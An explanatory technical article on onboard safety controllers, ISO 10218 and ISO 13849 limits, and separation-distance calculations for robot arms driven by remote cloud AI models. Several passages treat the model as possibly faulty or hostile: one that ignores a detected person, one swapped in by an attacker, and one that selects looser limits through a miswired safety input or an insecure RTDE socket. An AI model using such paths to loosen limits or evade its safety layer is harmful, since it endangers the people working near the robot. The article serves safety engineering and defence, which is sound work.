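# Onboard safety layers that limit what a remote AI model can make a robot do

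## How a remote model drives a robot and where the onboard safety layer sits

An onboard safety layer is the hardware and software on a robot that can limit or stop its motion without relying on the AI model that directs it. Factories used speed limits, emergency stops and fenced work zones long before AI models drove robots. Some robots now take commands from a remote model, an AI model that runs off the robot, usually in a data center, and sends goals or motions over a network. The model runs remotely mostly because of weight and power. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot can hardly carry the computers that a model with billions of parameters needs. The safety layer stays on the robot, and its limits on position, speed, force and distance from people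 apply whatever the model commands.

For example, a warehouse arm with 20 kg of moving mass might carry a 5 kg payload near people at up to 1.0 m/s. Together, the arm and payload would have at most 12.5 joules of kinetic energy, about what a 5 kg weight gains by falling 25 cm. If a single cloud model serves 10,000 of these arms at many sites, a fault in the model can reach every site within an hour.

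### One command, from the data center to the motors

When a supervisor tells the arm to clear a bench, a reasoning model in some recent systems first breaks the job into steps. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google's version, in which the reasoning model monitors the room, plans, and passes each step to a vision-language-action model (VLA), a learned model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. Customers reach the reasoning model through an interface on Google's servers (Google DeepMind, 2026). Planning of this kind is slow. *Bridging Task Planning and Execution for Language-Conditioned Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) used a general vision-language model for perception, planning, scheduling and validation on a two-armed robot, and these steps together took 41.9 seconds with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 91.4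 seconds with GPT-o3. Whoever operates the model can alter the plan at this stage, and so can anyone who controls the written instructions or camera images it receives.

The VLA works much faster. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes one in two pieces: a large backbone in the cloud, which answers a query in under 160 milliseconds, and a small decoder on the robot's own computer. From camera image to motion takes about 250 milliseconds, in which time the example arm can travel 25 cm. Each answer contains a batch of successive small movements, called an action chunk, so the robot still receives a new target 50 times a second. (Google has released newer VLAs since, the latest being the one that Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced in November.)

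Chunks matter for safety because the robot may carry out a whole chunk before the model sees the results. In *vla.cpp* (2026), an industrial arm executed 25 actions per reply at 20 actions per second, which is 1.25 seconds of motion. The arm then stood still until the next chunk arrived, after a round trip of 111 to 3,653 milliseconds depending on the computing backend. At full speed, the example arm could move 1.25 m while executing one such chunk.

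Other designs remove the pause. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) starts each new request early, so that an action is always ready. In a design by Peng and colleagues, the cloud model sends a compressed description of the task instead of movements, and a small learned component on the robot combines the latest description, however old, with the current camera view. With one second of added network delay, a real arm using this design completed 80% of trials with static objects and 70% with moving ones, while the comparison method completed none. There were only ten trials per condition, but the lesson for an assessor doesn't depend on the exact percentages. A robot that copes this well with a slow network may also keep moving after the network or the cloud model has failed. For safety purposes, the learned component is part of the model even though it runs on the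 robot, because it acts on whatever the cloud last sent.

*Pixel* (2026) includes a remote mode in which the robot sends camera images and the instruction over an ordinary two-way internet connection and receives a chunk in return, while decoding, queueing and whole-body control stay on the robot. The network delay can be small. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* cites 13 milliseconds for one VLA over a wired link in perfect conditions. Anyone who controls the server or manages to tamper with the connection can choose the robot's movements. In *Pixel*, they may also be able to change the normalization statistics, the scaling numbers that relate the model's values to physical quantities, because the server supplies these when the connection opens. Wrong statistics could stretch or shift every movement, even if the model itself were sound.

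The targets then go to the robot's ordinary controller, which turns them into motor currents. According to the *Real-Time Data Exchange (RTDE) Guide* (2019) from Universal Robots, a Danish maker of arms that work near people, an outside program can connect to the controller and read its state up to 500 times a second on the company's e-Series arms. The program can also set the speed slider, switch digital outputs, and fill general-purpose registers, which a program on the robot can use as motion targets. These inputs keep their last value when no new one arrives, so a gap in updates does not act as a stop command. Visual Components' *Universal Robots RTDE Plugin*, a manual for simulation software, calls the RTDE socket insecure, which suggests that an intruder on the local network could write to it without going through the cloud.

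The ordinary controller itself slows some planned movements, and the reasons it reports include the safety limits on tool speed, elbow speed, momentum, stopping time and stopping distance. The robot will therefore often respond to a request to move too fast by moving more slowly than requested. This prevents needless stops, but the safety assurance comes from the next component.

That component is the safety controller, a separate, certified part of the control system that monitors limits and stops the robot when it crosses one. On these arms, Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* lists limits on joint position and speed, tool speed, force, momentum and power, as well as planes that bound the workspace. If the arm exceeds a limit, the safety controller removes power from the drives, either immediately or after a controlled stop, so the motors cannot carry out a command, whoever sent it. An outside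 program can read the safety mode and status through the RTDE interface, but the interface has no field for writing them. The relevant delay at this step is the time the arm takes to stop, and the safety controller monitors limits on both that time and the distance the arm travels while stopping.

### Why the model drops out of the argument

The safety layer's decisions depend only on the requested motion and the measured state of the robot and its surroundings. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a review by the head of a company in this field, gives a convenient notation. The requested action is *a*, the state is *s*, and each limit is a function *c*(*a*, *s*). The layer permits motion while every *c* is at or below zero and intervenes otherwise. For the example arm's speed limit, *c* is the speed minus 1.0 m/s.

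That rule does not refer to the model, so if the layer enforces the limit for every possible action, it does so for every possible model, including one that is badly trained or that an attacker has swapped in. Engineers therefore don't need to test the cloud model to show that the arm will stay near 1.0 m/s, and the operator can replace the model without redoing that part of the safety case. The model's confidence doesn't affect the limit either. Or notes that a model can rate an action as highly probable when it is physically unsafe.

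Safety features inside the model lack this property. Parada reports that the Gemini reasoning model can detect when someone comes too close and trigger a safe stop. That should prevent some accidents, but a faulty model may miss the person, and a hostile one could detect them and not stop. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes a similar feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", where safety-rated means built and assessed to a stated reliability. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the documentation for a VLA that runs without a network, recommends that customers use low-level controllers for collision avoidance and force control, plus hardware-specific functional safety mechanisms.

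The safety layer's independence from the model assumes that the sensors work correctly, the safety configuration has not been altered, and the model has no path to the safety controller.

Sensors can fail without anyone noticing. In an example from Or, a warehouse robot moves at 1.2 m/s and needs 0.95 m to stop safely. An obstruction cuts its reliable clearance to 0.8 m, but an out-of-date map still shows free space, and a low-level controller that treats the map as valid accepts the command. The rule worked correctly, but the *s* it used was false. Joint sensors inside an arm are comparatively easy to duplicate and cross-check, so a speed or position limit is more reliable than a limit that depends on finding people in a cluttered room. The safety layer is even weaker if it shares its map or cameras with the model, because one fault then affects both.

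The safety configuration is the stored set of limits, zones and safety inputs that the safety controller enforces. Even a perfectly reliable controller will enforce a wrong setting. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* warns that settings other than those the risk assessment calls for can leave hazards in place. Someone may enter wrong settings by mistake, or an attacker may change them remotely, which a separate section covers.

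Whether a remote model can reach the safety controller depends partly on wiring, and an installer can create a path by accident. Universal Robots' arms store two sets of limits, normal and reduced, and a safety input selects between them. Outside programs connected through RTDE can switch the arm's ordinary digital outputs. If an installer wired those outputs to that input, perhaps to let the software slow the arm near people, the outside program would control which limits apply. A hostile model could then select the looser normal limits without the safety controller registering a fault.

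### Functional safety

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with protections that depend on a control system working correctly. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a guide for Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes the usual procedure, which begins with a risk assessment. The designer defines the machine's limits and intended use, including reasonably foreseeable misuse, identifies the hazards, and estimates each risk from the severity and probability of harm. For a robot arm controlled by a remote model, a cautious assessor would count as foreseeable any command that the interface accepts.

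Where redesign cannot remove a hazard, the designer usually adds a safety function, a single monitored protection with a defined response. Each safety function links a sensor, logic and an actuator. For the example arm's speed limit, the joint sensors measure the speed, the safety controller compares it with the limit, and a power switch acts if the arm is too fast. The response brings the robot to a safe state, often standstill. Designers use redundancy so that a single fault cannot disable the protection. Universal Robots, for example, builds its safety functions to an arrangement called Category 3, which has two independent channels. Both channels can still fail together from a shared cause such as overheating or contamination, and Hauke and colleagues describe a points system under which designers must show they have taken countermeasures.

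ISO 13849 grades the reliability of safety functions by performance level (PL), from a to e. The required level depends on whether injury would be serious, whether people are often exposed, and whether they could avoid the harm, according to a decision tree reproduced by the compliance website Certifico. A head injury from the example arm could be serious, and people work beside it all day, so the required level is PL d if they can usually get out of the way and PL e if they scarcely can. Their ability to avoid harm is hard to judge when a remote model drives the arm. Hauke and colleagues mention that slow movement lets a person escape, but the model may also produce a motion that nobody on site has seen before, and experience of the arm then helps less. Universal Robots' safety functions reach PL d, so an assessor who arrives at PL e for a similar arm would have to reduce the risk in another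 way, such as lowering the arm's speed.

Each grade corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave the function unable to protect. The ranges in the table come from *PL (Performance Level)* by Keyence, which makes industrial sensors. The last column applies them to the example fleet of 10,000 arms running around the clock.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours, one safety function | Average time between such failures across 10,000 arms |
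|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | 1 to 10 hours |
| b | 3 to 10 | 10 to 33 hours |
| c | 1 to 3 | 33 to 100 hours |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 100 to 1,000 hours |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1,000 to 10,000 hours |

PL d means that each arm's speed limit has between a 1 in 10 million and a 1 in 1 million chance of failing dangerously in any hour. Such a failure is very rare for a single arm, but across the fleet one would happen every few days or weeks. If nobody found or repaired the failures, between 9 and 88 arms would lack a working speed limit after a year.

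A failed speed limit hurts nobody while the commands stay slow, and with a well-behaved model the limit might not be needed for years. If a bad model commanded every arm to move at full speed, all the failed limits would be exposed at once. More than 99% of the fleet would still be under control, which is a strong result for a layer that needs no information about the model. But the failure rates cover random hardware faults. Hauke and colleagues treat design errors and software faults separately, as systematic faults, which designers must avoid through careful development because they are inherent in the design. In a fleet of 10,000 identical arms, every arm would have the same systematic fault.

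### The standards

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the manufacturer, and Part 2 covers the integrator, the firm that installs the robot with its gripper and guarding and assesses the risks of the finished application. A revision replaced the 2011 edition in February 2025, clarifying the functional safety requirements and adding cybersecurity requirements, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The revision also absorbed ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share space with people. That specification's requirements for the robot went into Part 1, and its requirements for the application, including the contact limits, went into Part 2.

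ISO 13849 covers the safety-related parts of control systems in all kinds of machines. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026) adds to this family a more exact method of calculating failure rates. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry, and it grades them by safety integrity level (SIL) instead of performance level (PL). IEC 62061, its counterpart for machinery, also uses SIL. Universal Robots equates PL d with SIL 2.

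The example arm falls under ISO 10218 only because it stands in a warehouse that is closed to the public. Part 1 of the standard does not cover healthcare robots, consumer products, service robots in public places, or the hazards of movement when an arm is mounted on a mobile base (ISO, 2025). *ISO 10218-1:2025*, from the American standards body ANSI, notes that the same principles can guide the design of other robots. But an integrator who put the example arm on wheels in a care home could not rely on Part 1 to show that it was safe.

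## Setting zone, speed and joint limits in the safety controller

The safety controller enforces the values that an integrator enters on a few settings screens, and these values determine most of what the safety layer can do. Universal Robots' *UR3e User Manual* (2026) documents the screens for a small arm that carries up to 3 kg, and the company's larger arms have the same kinds of limit. The integrator unlocks the screens with a password, and the arm stays powered off during the changes. The integrator must review and confirm the new values before powering the arm on again.

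### From the joints to the room

Each joint gets a range of allowed angles and a maximum turning speed. Joint speed needs its own limit because even a slow-moving tool can require a fast joint when it is close to the base. If the tool is 8 cm from the base's axis and moves sideways at 0.25 m/s, the base must turn at about 180 degrees per second, the UR3e's maximum. An elbow sticking out 25 cm would then move at nearly 0.8 m/s. Some arms also have physical limits, such as steel stops, that software cannot move. An older white paper from the robot maker ABB covers mechanical limits, position switches and limit switches.

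The tool speed limit applies at the flange (the plate that holds the tool) and at up to two points that the integrator defines on the tool. The elbow also has a speed limit. No point on a rigid link can move faster than both of its ends, so Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* treats these checks as equivalent to monitoring the whole arm.

Momentum is mass times speed, so the example arm and its payload have a momentum of at most 25 kg m/s at 1.0 m/s. A momentum limit of 20 kg m/s would hold the loaded arm to about 0.8 m/s and let it move faster when empty. The power limit caps the rate at which the joints do mechanical work, and the controller enforces it by reducing motor torque. A separate section below covers force limits, which matter when the arm touches someone.

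The controller also slows the arm whenever it is moving too fast to stop within the limits on stopping time and distance. If the example arm brakes steadily from 1.0 m/s to rest in 300 ms, it travels 15 cm. A stopping distance limit of 10 cm would hold it to about 0.8 m/s.

Safety planes are flat virtual walls that the tool may not cross. The integrator can place up to eight and decide for each whether it also restricts the elbow. The planes extend infinitely, so they can enclose a work area but cannot fence off a pillar inside it. FANUC's Dual Check Safety and KUKA's SafeOperation, the equivalent products from two other large robot makers, also support keep-out zones around an object. A tool direction limit confines the tool to a cone of angles, which is useful if the tool is sharp.

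Reduced mode, the stricter set of limits, starts when a safety input selects it or when the tool or elbow passes a trigger plane. The new limits can take up to 500 ms to apply after an input signal. The example arm can travel 50 cm in that time, so an integrator who uses a scanner to slow the arm must allow for that distance. A low input signal selects reduced mode, so a cut cable makes the limits stricter.

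Emergency stop buttons, scanners and light curtains also connect to the safety inputs. The integrator chooses whether the arm resumes work automatically after a scanner stops it or waits for a manual reset. With automatic resumption, the arm starts following the model again as soon as the scanner's zone is clear. A manual reset lets someone look first.

Every limit has a stated accuracy, and a cautious integrator tightens it by at least that amount. The table applies the UR3e's figures to the example arm.

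| Limit | Stated accuracy | Possible effect on the example arm |
|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 5° | About 9 cm at the tool, at a reach of 1 m |
| Tool speed | 50 mm/s | 1.05 m/s and 13.8 joules, instead of 1.0 m/s and 12.5 joules |
| Momentum | 3 kg m/s | 12% above a limit of 25 kg m/s |
| Safety plane | 40 mm | Tool 4 cm past the plane |
| Stopping time | 50 ms | Up to 5 cm more travel at full speed |

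### Two channels and three kinds of stop

In a typical two-channel design, each channel takes its own reading of every joint, calculates the tool's position and speed, and checks them against the limits. The channels also compare results. If one shoulder sensor slips by 2 degrees, then at a reach of 1 m its channel would place the tool about 3.5 cm from its true position. The controller treats the disagreement as a fault and stops the arm, without needing to work out which channel is right. The comparison cannot catch a mistake in the settings, because both channels use the same settings and will get the same wrong answer.

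Universal Robots rates each of its safety functions at fewer than 0.18 dangerous failures per million hours and tells integrators to add the failure rate of any connected device, such as a scanner. At 0.18, the fleet of 10,000 arms would have one such failure about every 23 days. A scanner rated at 0.3 would raise the total to 0.48, or one failure about every nine days.

The international standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories:

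- **Category 0** removes power from the motors immediately, and the arm comes to rest without following a planned path.
- **Category 1** brings the arm to rest under control and then removes power.
- **Category 2** brings the arm to rest and keeps the motors powered.

On the UR3e, a crossed limit or detected fault triggers a category 0 stop, the emergency stop button triggers category 1, and a scanner or light curtain triggers category 2. Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* instead states that a crossed limit can trigger category 1 or 0. In a category 2 stop, the safety controller checks that the arm stays still, so work can resume quickly.

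The safety controller does not monitor the gripper. An emergency stop cuts the power that the arm supplies to its tool, while a scanner stop leaves it on. A gripper that opens when it loses power would therefore drop the 5 kg payload in an emergency stop. Cutting power can also be dangerous if the robot has to balance, and a later section covers robots that fall when stopped.

Two stops of the same category can also have different response times. According to Universal Robots (2018), pressing the emergency stop on the previous generation of arms triggered two safety functions that differed in this way, one of which had a less redundant design. The integrator had to decide which response time to use when calculating the stopping distance.

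### A command to cross a plane at 1.5 m/s

Suppose the integrator has set a tool speed limit of 1.0 m/s and placed a safety plane between the example arm and an aisle. A fault or an attack then causes the remote model to send targets that would carry the tool across the plane at 1.5 m/s.

The ordinary controller normally slows the arm to 1.0 m/s, or stops it, before it crosses any limit. If the arm is still moving near the plane, the controller slows it further to allow for the expected stopping distance. With the 300 ms stop used above, braking would begin about 15 cm before the plane, and the arm would stop on the permitted side.

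If the ordinary controller is faulty too and passes the command on, the safety controller's tool speed limit acts. Assume that the arm gains speed at 3 m/s² and that the safety controller takes 50 ms to detect the violation and remove power. (An integrator would use measured values.) The highest speed is then the limit, plus its accuracy, plus the acceleration multiplied by the reaction time:

1.0 + 0.05 + (3 × 0.05) = 1.2 m/s

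The arm never reaches 1.5 m/s, but at 1.2 m/s it has 18 joules of kinetic energy, 44% more than at the 1.0 m/s limit. An assessor who treats the limit as the worst case will underestimate the possible impact energy.

The plane needs a similar margin. If the arm keeps to 1.0 m/s but the ordinary controller fails to slow it near the plane, a cautious calculation assumes that the stop begins only when the tool reaches the plane. The tool could then overshoot by 24 cm: 4 cm because of the plane's limited accuracy, 5 cm during the reaction time and 15 cm while braking. If the plane is the only protection for people in the aisle, it needs to be at least that far from them.

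The model never controls the limit, the type of stop or whether the stop happens. After a violation, the arm enters recovery mode, which prevents programs on the robot from running, including the one that carries out the model's targets. A person can move the arm back at up to 250 mm/s, but this needs care because recovery mode disables the limits on joint position, tool position and tool direction.

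### Common setup errors

The calculation above depends on correct settings. Epson, another robot maker, requires people who use its controllers' safety functions to take its installation or maintenance training.

One error is to leave the limits too loose. Universal Robots warns that the UR3e's factory presets, which are chosen on a slider from most to least restricted, are only suggestions. With a conventional program, loose limits may go unnoticed for years, because a program written to move at 0.5 m/s never reaches a limit of 3 m/s. A remote model can command any speed up to the limit. At 3 m/s, roughly the UR3e's top tool speed, the example arm would have 112.5 joules of kinetic energy, nine times as much as at 1.0 m/s.

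Another mistake is to leave the tool out of the geometry. The default tool has no length or radius, so the controller monitors only the flange and the elbow. A gripper that extends 20 cm beyond the flange could then reach 20 cm past a safety plane. Its tip can also exceed the speed limit undetected, because a wrist joint swinging the gripper at 360 degrees per second can move the tip about 1.3 m/s faster than the flange. The settings screen shows a warning until the integrator adds a tool, but the controller cannot check whether the dimensions are right.

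A model that chooses what to pick up may grip a long rod at one end, leaving the rod sticking out beyond the tool the integrator defined. The integrator can surround the tool with a sphere of up to 30 cm in radius, which should cover the largest object the model could lift. The planes restrict only the tool spheres and the elbow, so another part of the arm may still cross a plane.

A safety plane can also end up in the wrong place if someone moves the furniture. The integrator creates a plane by copying a reference surface, such as a bench top, into the safety settings. If someone later redefines that surface, the plane stays where it was and a warning icon appears.

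The controller measures positions and speeds relative to the robot's base, so an arm on a rail or cart needs extra protection. If the cart moves forward at 0.8 m/s and the tool moves forward at 1.0 m/s relative to the base, the tool passes a bystander at 1.8 m/s without the controller registering a violation. The arm and payload would have about 40 joules of kinetic energy, and the safety planes would move with the cart.

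The UR3e displays a safety checksum, a short code that changes with the safety settings, to help staff notice edits. Technicians can compare codes to find an arm that differs from the rest of the fleet, but this won't reveal a mistake copied to all 10,000 arms, because every arm will show the same code.

### What the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 changed

The new edition addresses some of these problems. Roberta Nelson Shea, who has chaired the ISO working group on robot safety and works for Universal Robots' parent company, explains in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) that manufacturers must now tell integrators how to apply the robot's safety functions to external axes, including how the speed limit works when the whole base moves. Part 1 does not cover the movement of mobile robots themselves, but the United States has a separate series of standards for these robots, R15.08. The final part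 of that series covers the responsibilities of companies that use the robots, as Automation World reported in *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026).

Nelson Shea counts more than 20 required safety functions in Part 1, up from just a few in 2011. Universal Robots counts 15, up from four, probably because the two group the functions differently. Either way, many protections that manufacturers used to provide by choice, or from a careful reading of the old text, are now explicit requirements.

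The required reliability now varies more between safety functions. The 2011 edition generally required PL d and a two-channel design. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by committee member Matthias Umbreit, explains that Part 2 now lists a default level for each safety function, and that a designer may depart from it after a more thorough risk assessment. The default is PL d for the protective stop, which a scanner triggers, and PL c for the emergency stop. An emergency stop works only if somebody presses it, so it should never be the main protection.

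ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the new Part 1, also divides robots into two classes. Jacek Taczała, a product manager at Mitsubishi Electric, gives the limits for Class I as 10 kg of mass, 50 newtons of force and 250 mm/s. Class II covers robots above those limits. A Class I robot at its limits has about 0.3 joules of kinetic energy, one-fortieth of the example arm's maximum. Its safety functions usually need only PL b, according to IBF Solutions. The class depends on the robot's design, so an integrator cannot move the 20 kg example arm into Class I by setting a low speed limit.

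The rules on modes affect remote models more directly. Under the new edition of ISO 10218, a robot runs in either automatic or manual mode, with no separate collaborative mode. In manual mode, it moves only while a person holds an enabling switch in its middle position, and it stops if the person lets go or squeezes hard. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview with staff at a controller maker, adds that a Class II robot's speed must be safely monitored in manual reduced-speed mode.

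A safety function called single point of control allows only one source at a time to command the robot. Universal Robots plans to implement it so that outside programs need explicit permission, cannot start motion while someone has control through the handheld pendant, and lose control whenever a person at the pendant takes it back. This would protect a technician working within the arm's reach if a model suddenly sent a command. According to the current UR3e documentation, an outside program can switch the robot between automatic and manual mode over the network, and the enabling switch has no effect in automatic mode.

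Many arms in use lack these protections. Universal Robots' current arms are certified to the 2011 edition, and the company aims for certification to the 2025 edition by January 2027. Existing arms can receive the new software free, but they still will not comply with the 2025 edition. A fleet bought over several years may therefore contain arms built to both editions, so an assessor has to check which protections each arm has.

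The new edition also drops the terms "collaborative robot" and "collaborative operation". According to ISO, only an application can be collaborative, or be verified and validated as such. The example arm might pass with a padded gripper and cardboard boxes but fail with a knife, even with the same safety controller and certificate. The functions that make the application safe for people can be in the robot, in a separate device such as a scanner, or in both.

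## Keeping enough distance from people to stop in time

The limits in the safety controller make a collision with a person less severe, but they don't prevent it. In speed and separation monitoring (SSM), the safety layer is meant to prevent collisions by slowing or stopping the robot so that it is at rest before a person can reach it. An integrator who uses SSM must calculate the protective separation distance, which is how close a person may come before the arm has to start stopping. Certifico's extract from ISO/TS 15066 defines it as the shortest permissible distance between any person in the shared workspace and any moving hazardous part of the robot system. The formula for it is now in a binding annex of ISO 10218-2, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026).

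### Adding up the distance

The formula has five terms:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z

Suppose a person walks toward the example arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves toward the person at 1.0 m/s. The sensor and the safety controller together take 0.1 s to react, and the arm then brakes steadily for 0.4 s. (The earlier calculations assumed 0.05 s for the controller alone and a 0.3 s stop, but a loaded arm at full stretch can take longer.)

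- **S_h**, human travel, is the distance the person covers until the arm is at rest: 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8 m.
- **S_r** is the distance the arm covers while the system reacts: 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1 m.
- **S_s** is the stopping distance. The arm's average speed while braking is 0.5 m/s, so it travels 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 m.
- **C**, the intrusion distance, is how far a hand or arm can get past the edge of the sensor's zone before the sensor detects it.
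- **Z** allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. C and Z together come to 0.3 m here.

The total is 1.4 m, more than half of which is the distance the person walks. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Pupa, Arrfou and colleagues, 2021) gives the general version, in which the first three terms are integrals of speed over time. These integrals reduce to the products above when speeds are constant and braking is steady.

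At 0.25 m/s, the same braking stops the arm in 0.1 s. The person then covers 0.32 m and the arm about 0.04 m, so the required distance falls by 0.74 m to 0.66 m. However, a 1 m movement takes 4 s instead of 1 s.

The shorter distance is safe only if the safety controller enforces the 0.25 m/s limit. If the limit is still 1.0 m/s and the model happens to be moving the arm at 0.25 m/s when someone steps in, the model could command full speed during the 0.1 s reaction time. An arm that accelerates at 3 m/s² would then reach 0.55 m/s before it starts to brake. The distance needed would be 0.91 m, about 25 cm more than the 0.66 m the integrator allowed.

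### Walking speed and reach

The 1.6 m/s comes from ISO 13855, the standard for positioning protective devices around machines. Its latest revision is ISO (2024). Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the current values as 1.6 m/s for walking and 2.0 m/s for hands and arms. If the faster value produces a distance above 500 mm, the integrator may recalculate with 1.6 m/s, but the result must be at least 500 mm. No distance may be under 100 mm. Anyone measuring the response time of a new machine must use the longest of ten measurements.

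The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 also adds a term for a hazard that moves. For the example arm at a constant 1.0 m/s, this term is 0.3 m, the same as S_r and S_s together. The term can also include acceleration during the reaction time, which matters with a remote model for the reason just given. However, ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025) still refers to the 2010 edition, so an assessor should check which edition an integrator used.

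*3D detection zone* (2026), from DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, found walking and hand speeds consistent with the standard's values. The twenty participants worked at a real turntable beside a virtual robot.

The 0.3 m for C and Z is harder to justify, because it depends on the smallest object that the sensor can detect. DGUV's method gives almost exactly 0.3 m for a sensor that detects objects 40 mm wide: 208 mm of reach, 50 mm of position error and 40 mm for the object itself. If the sensor detects only objects at least 55 mm wide, it may not detect an arm until the elbow, and C and Z total 0.49 m. At 70 mm, it can miss a person's whole outstretched arm. C and Z then total 0.97 m, and the example robot arm needs 2.07 m of distance instead of 1.4 m.

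### Sensors and zones

A light curtain is a row of light beams that acts as an electronic fence. A laser scanner sweeps a flat fan of light, usually near the floor, and the integrator draws zones within it. In a common arrangement, the robot slows down when a person is in the outer warning field and stops when a person is in the inner protective field. The cells in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) reduce the speed steadily between the two boundaries.

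Fixed zones are simple, but the integrator must assume that the arm is always stretched out toward the person. If the example arm has a 1 m reach, its protective field must extend 2.1 m from the base: 1 m of reach, 0.8 m of human travel and 0.3 m for C and Z. The arm's travel adds nothing because the arm cannot move beyond its reach. Anyone who enters this circle of about 14 m² stops the arm, even when the arm is folded away on the far side.

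A warning field needs even more space. Reduced mode on a Universal Robots arm can take 0.5 s to apply, during which the person can move 0.8 m and the arm 0.5 m. The arm must therefore get the signal when the person is nearly 2 m away if it is to slow to 0.25 m/s by the time the person is 0.66 m away.

Continuous monitoring instead measures the distance between the person and each moving part of the robot, so the permitted speed depends on where the arm actually is. Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, compared the two approaches using a depth camera and software that locates a person's joints. A person repeatedly reached into the workspace while an arm moved objects. The arm finished soonest when it slowed and stopped according to the distances between body parts and robot parts, but the fastest version stopped only for the person's head. The camera was not safety-rated.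 ISO 13855 covers some 3D sensors, including laser scanners and stereo cameras built as protective equipment, but DGUV notes that the standard has no specific rules for positioning their zones.

Sensors on the robot's surface can detect people the cameras cannot see. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (Escaida Navarro, Mühlbacher-Karrer and colleagues, 2021) gives their range as roughly 50 cm or less. At 50 cm, the formula limits the example arm to about 0.4 m/s even with C and Z at zero, so surface sensors alone are suitable only for a slow arm.

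The same formula determines how fast an arm may run when external cameras show that nobody is near. Researchers also try to shrink the distance by predicting the person's movement. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses the person's measured acceleration. The section on checking commands returns to such methods.

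### Why delay matters so much

During the reaction time, the person and the arm approach each other at full speed, 2.6 m/s in the example, so every extra 0.1 s of delay adds 26 cm to the required distance. An extra 0.1 s of braking adds 21 cm, because the arm is slowing down.

Suppose that running the detection software on a computer outside the robot adds a delay of 0.2 s. The person covers another 0.32 m and the arm another 0.2 m, so the protective separation distance rises from 1.4 m to 1.92 m. With continuous monitoring, the delay means that the arm has to move more slowly. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (Tonola, Faroni and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to give the highest safe speed at each distance. The table applies this version to the example arm.

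| Distance from person to arm | Highest speed, 0.1 s reaction | Highest speed, 0.3 s reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 m | 1.00 m/s | 0.59 m/s |
| 1.2 m | 0.82 m/s | 0.41 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.62 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.41 m/s | 0.02 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.18 m/s | 0 |

The formula must use the longest possible delay, not the average. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that functional safety standards require designers to use worst-case execution times for software that detects people. An ordinary internet connection has no guaranteed maximum delay. The slowest round trip in *vla.cpp*, 3,653 milliseconds, would add 9.5 m to the required distance. An integrator who still wanted to detect people remotely would have to set a deadline for each result, use that deadline in the formula, and have the safety controller stop the arm whenever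 a result was late. Brief network delays could then stop the arm even when nobody was nearby. Remote detection also exposes the safety layer to the same faults and intruders as the model.

### Published distances that are too short

Several published calculations leave out part of the formula, usually the time needed to detect the person. An integrator who copies the result would let people get too close to the robot.

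Escaida Navarro and colleagues calculate a separation distance of 0.236 m for a UR10e, a larger arm from Universal Robots, moving at 5 m/s. They state that this excludes intrusion distance and the uncertainty in the person's position. But their reaction time is only 4 milliseconds, two cycles of the robot's control loop, which leaves no time for a sensor to detect anyone. They also assume that the arm stops within 50 mm in 100 milliseconds, but steady braking from 5 m/s over that time takes 250 mm. A stopping distance of 50 mm would fit a starting speed of 1 m/s. Using 250 mm raises the separation distance to 0.44 m, and adding 0.1 s for detection raises it to about 1.1 m, still without intrusion distance or position uncertainty.

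Svarny and colleagues calculated a distance of 1.17 m using numbers close to this section's example, with a speed of 1.0 m/s, a 0.1 s reaction and a 0.43 s stop. They started timing when the software issued the stop signal, so their figure leaves out the time needed for the camera to capture an image and the software to find the person. If those steps take another 0.1 s, the distance becomes 1.43 m before adding C and Z.

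In *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration*, Amaya-Mejía, Duque-Suárez and colleagues (2022) calculated a separation distance of 800 mm for a small arm but measured it from the robot's base. With its gripper, the arm reaches 663 mm, so a person at the boundary could be 137 mm from the gripper and touch it in 86 milliseconds. The formula had assumed that the robot would take 400 milliseconds to stop. The team argued that the system was safe because the measured stops averaged 64 milliseconds with one person present and 76 with two. However, individual stops could have taken longer, and the measurements excluded the time the software took to locate the person. Adding the arm's reach to the 800 mm would have put the boundary about 1.46 m from the base.

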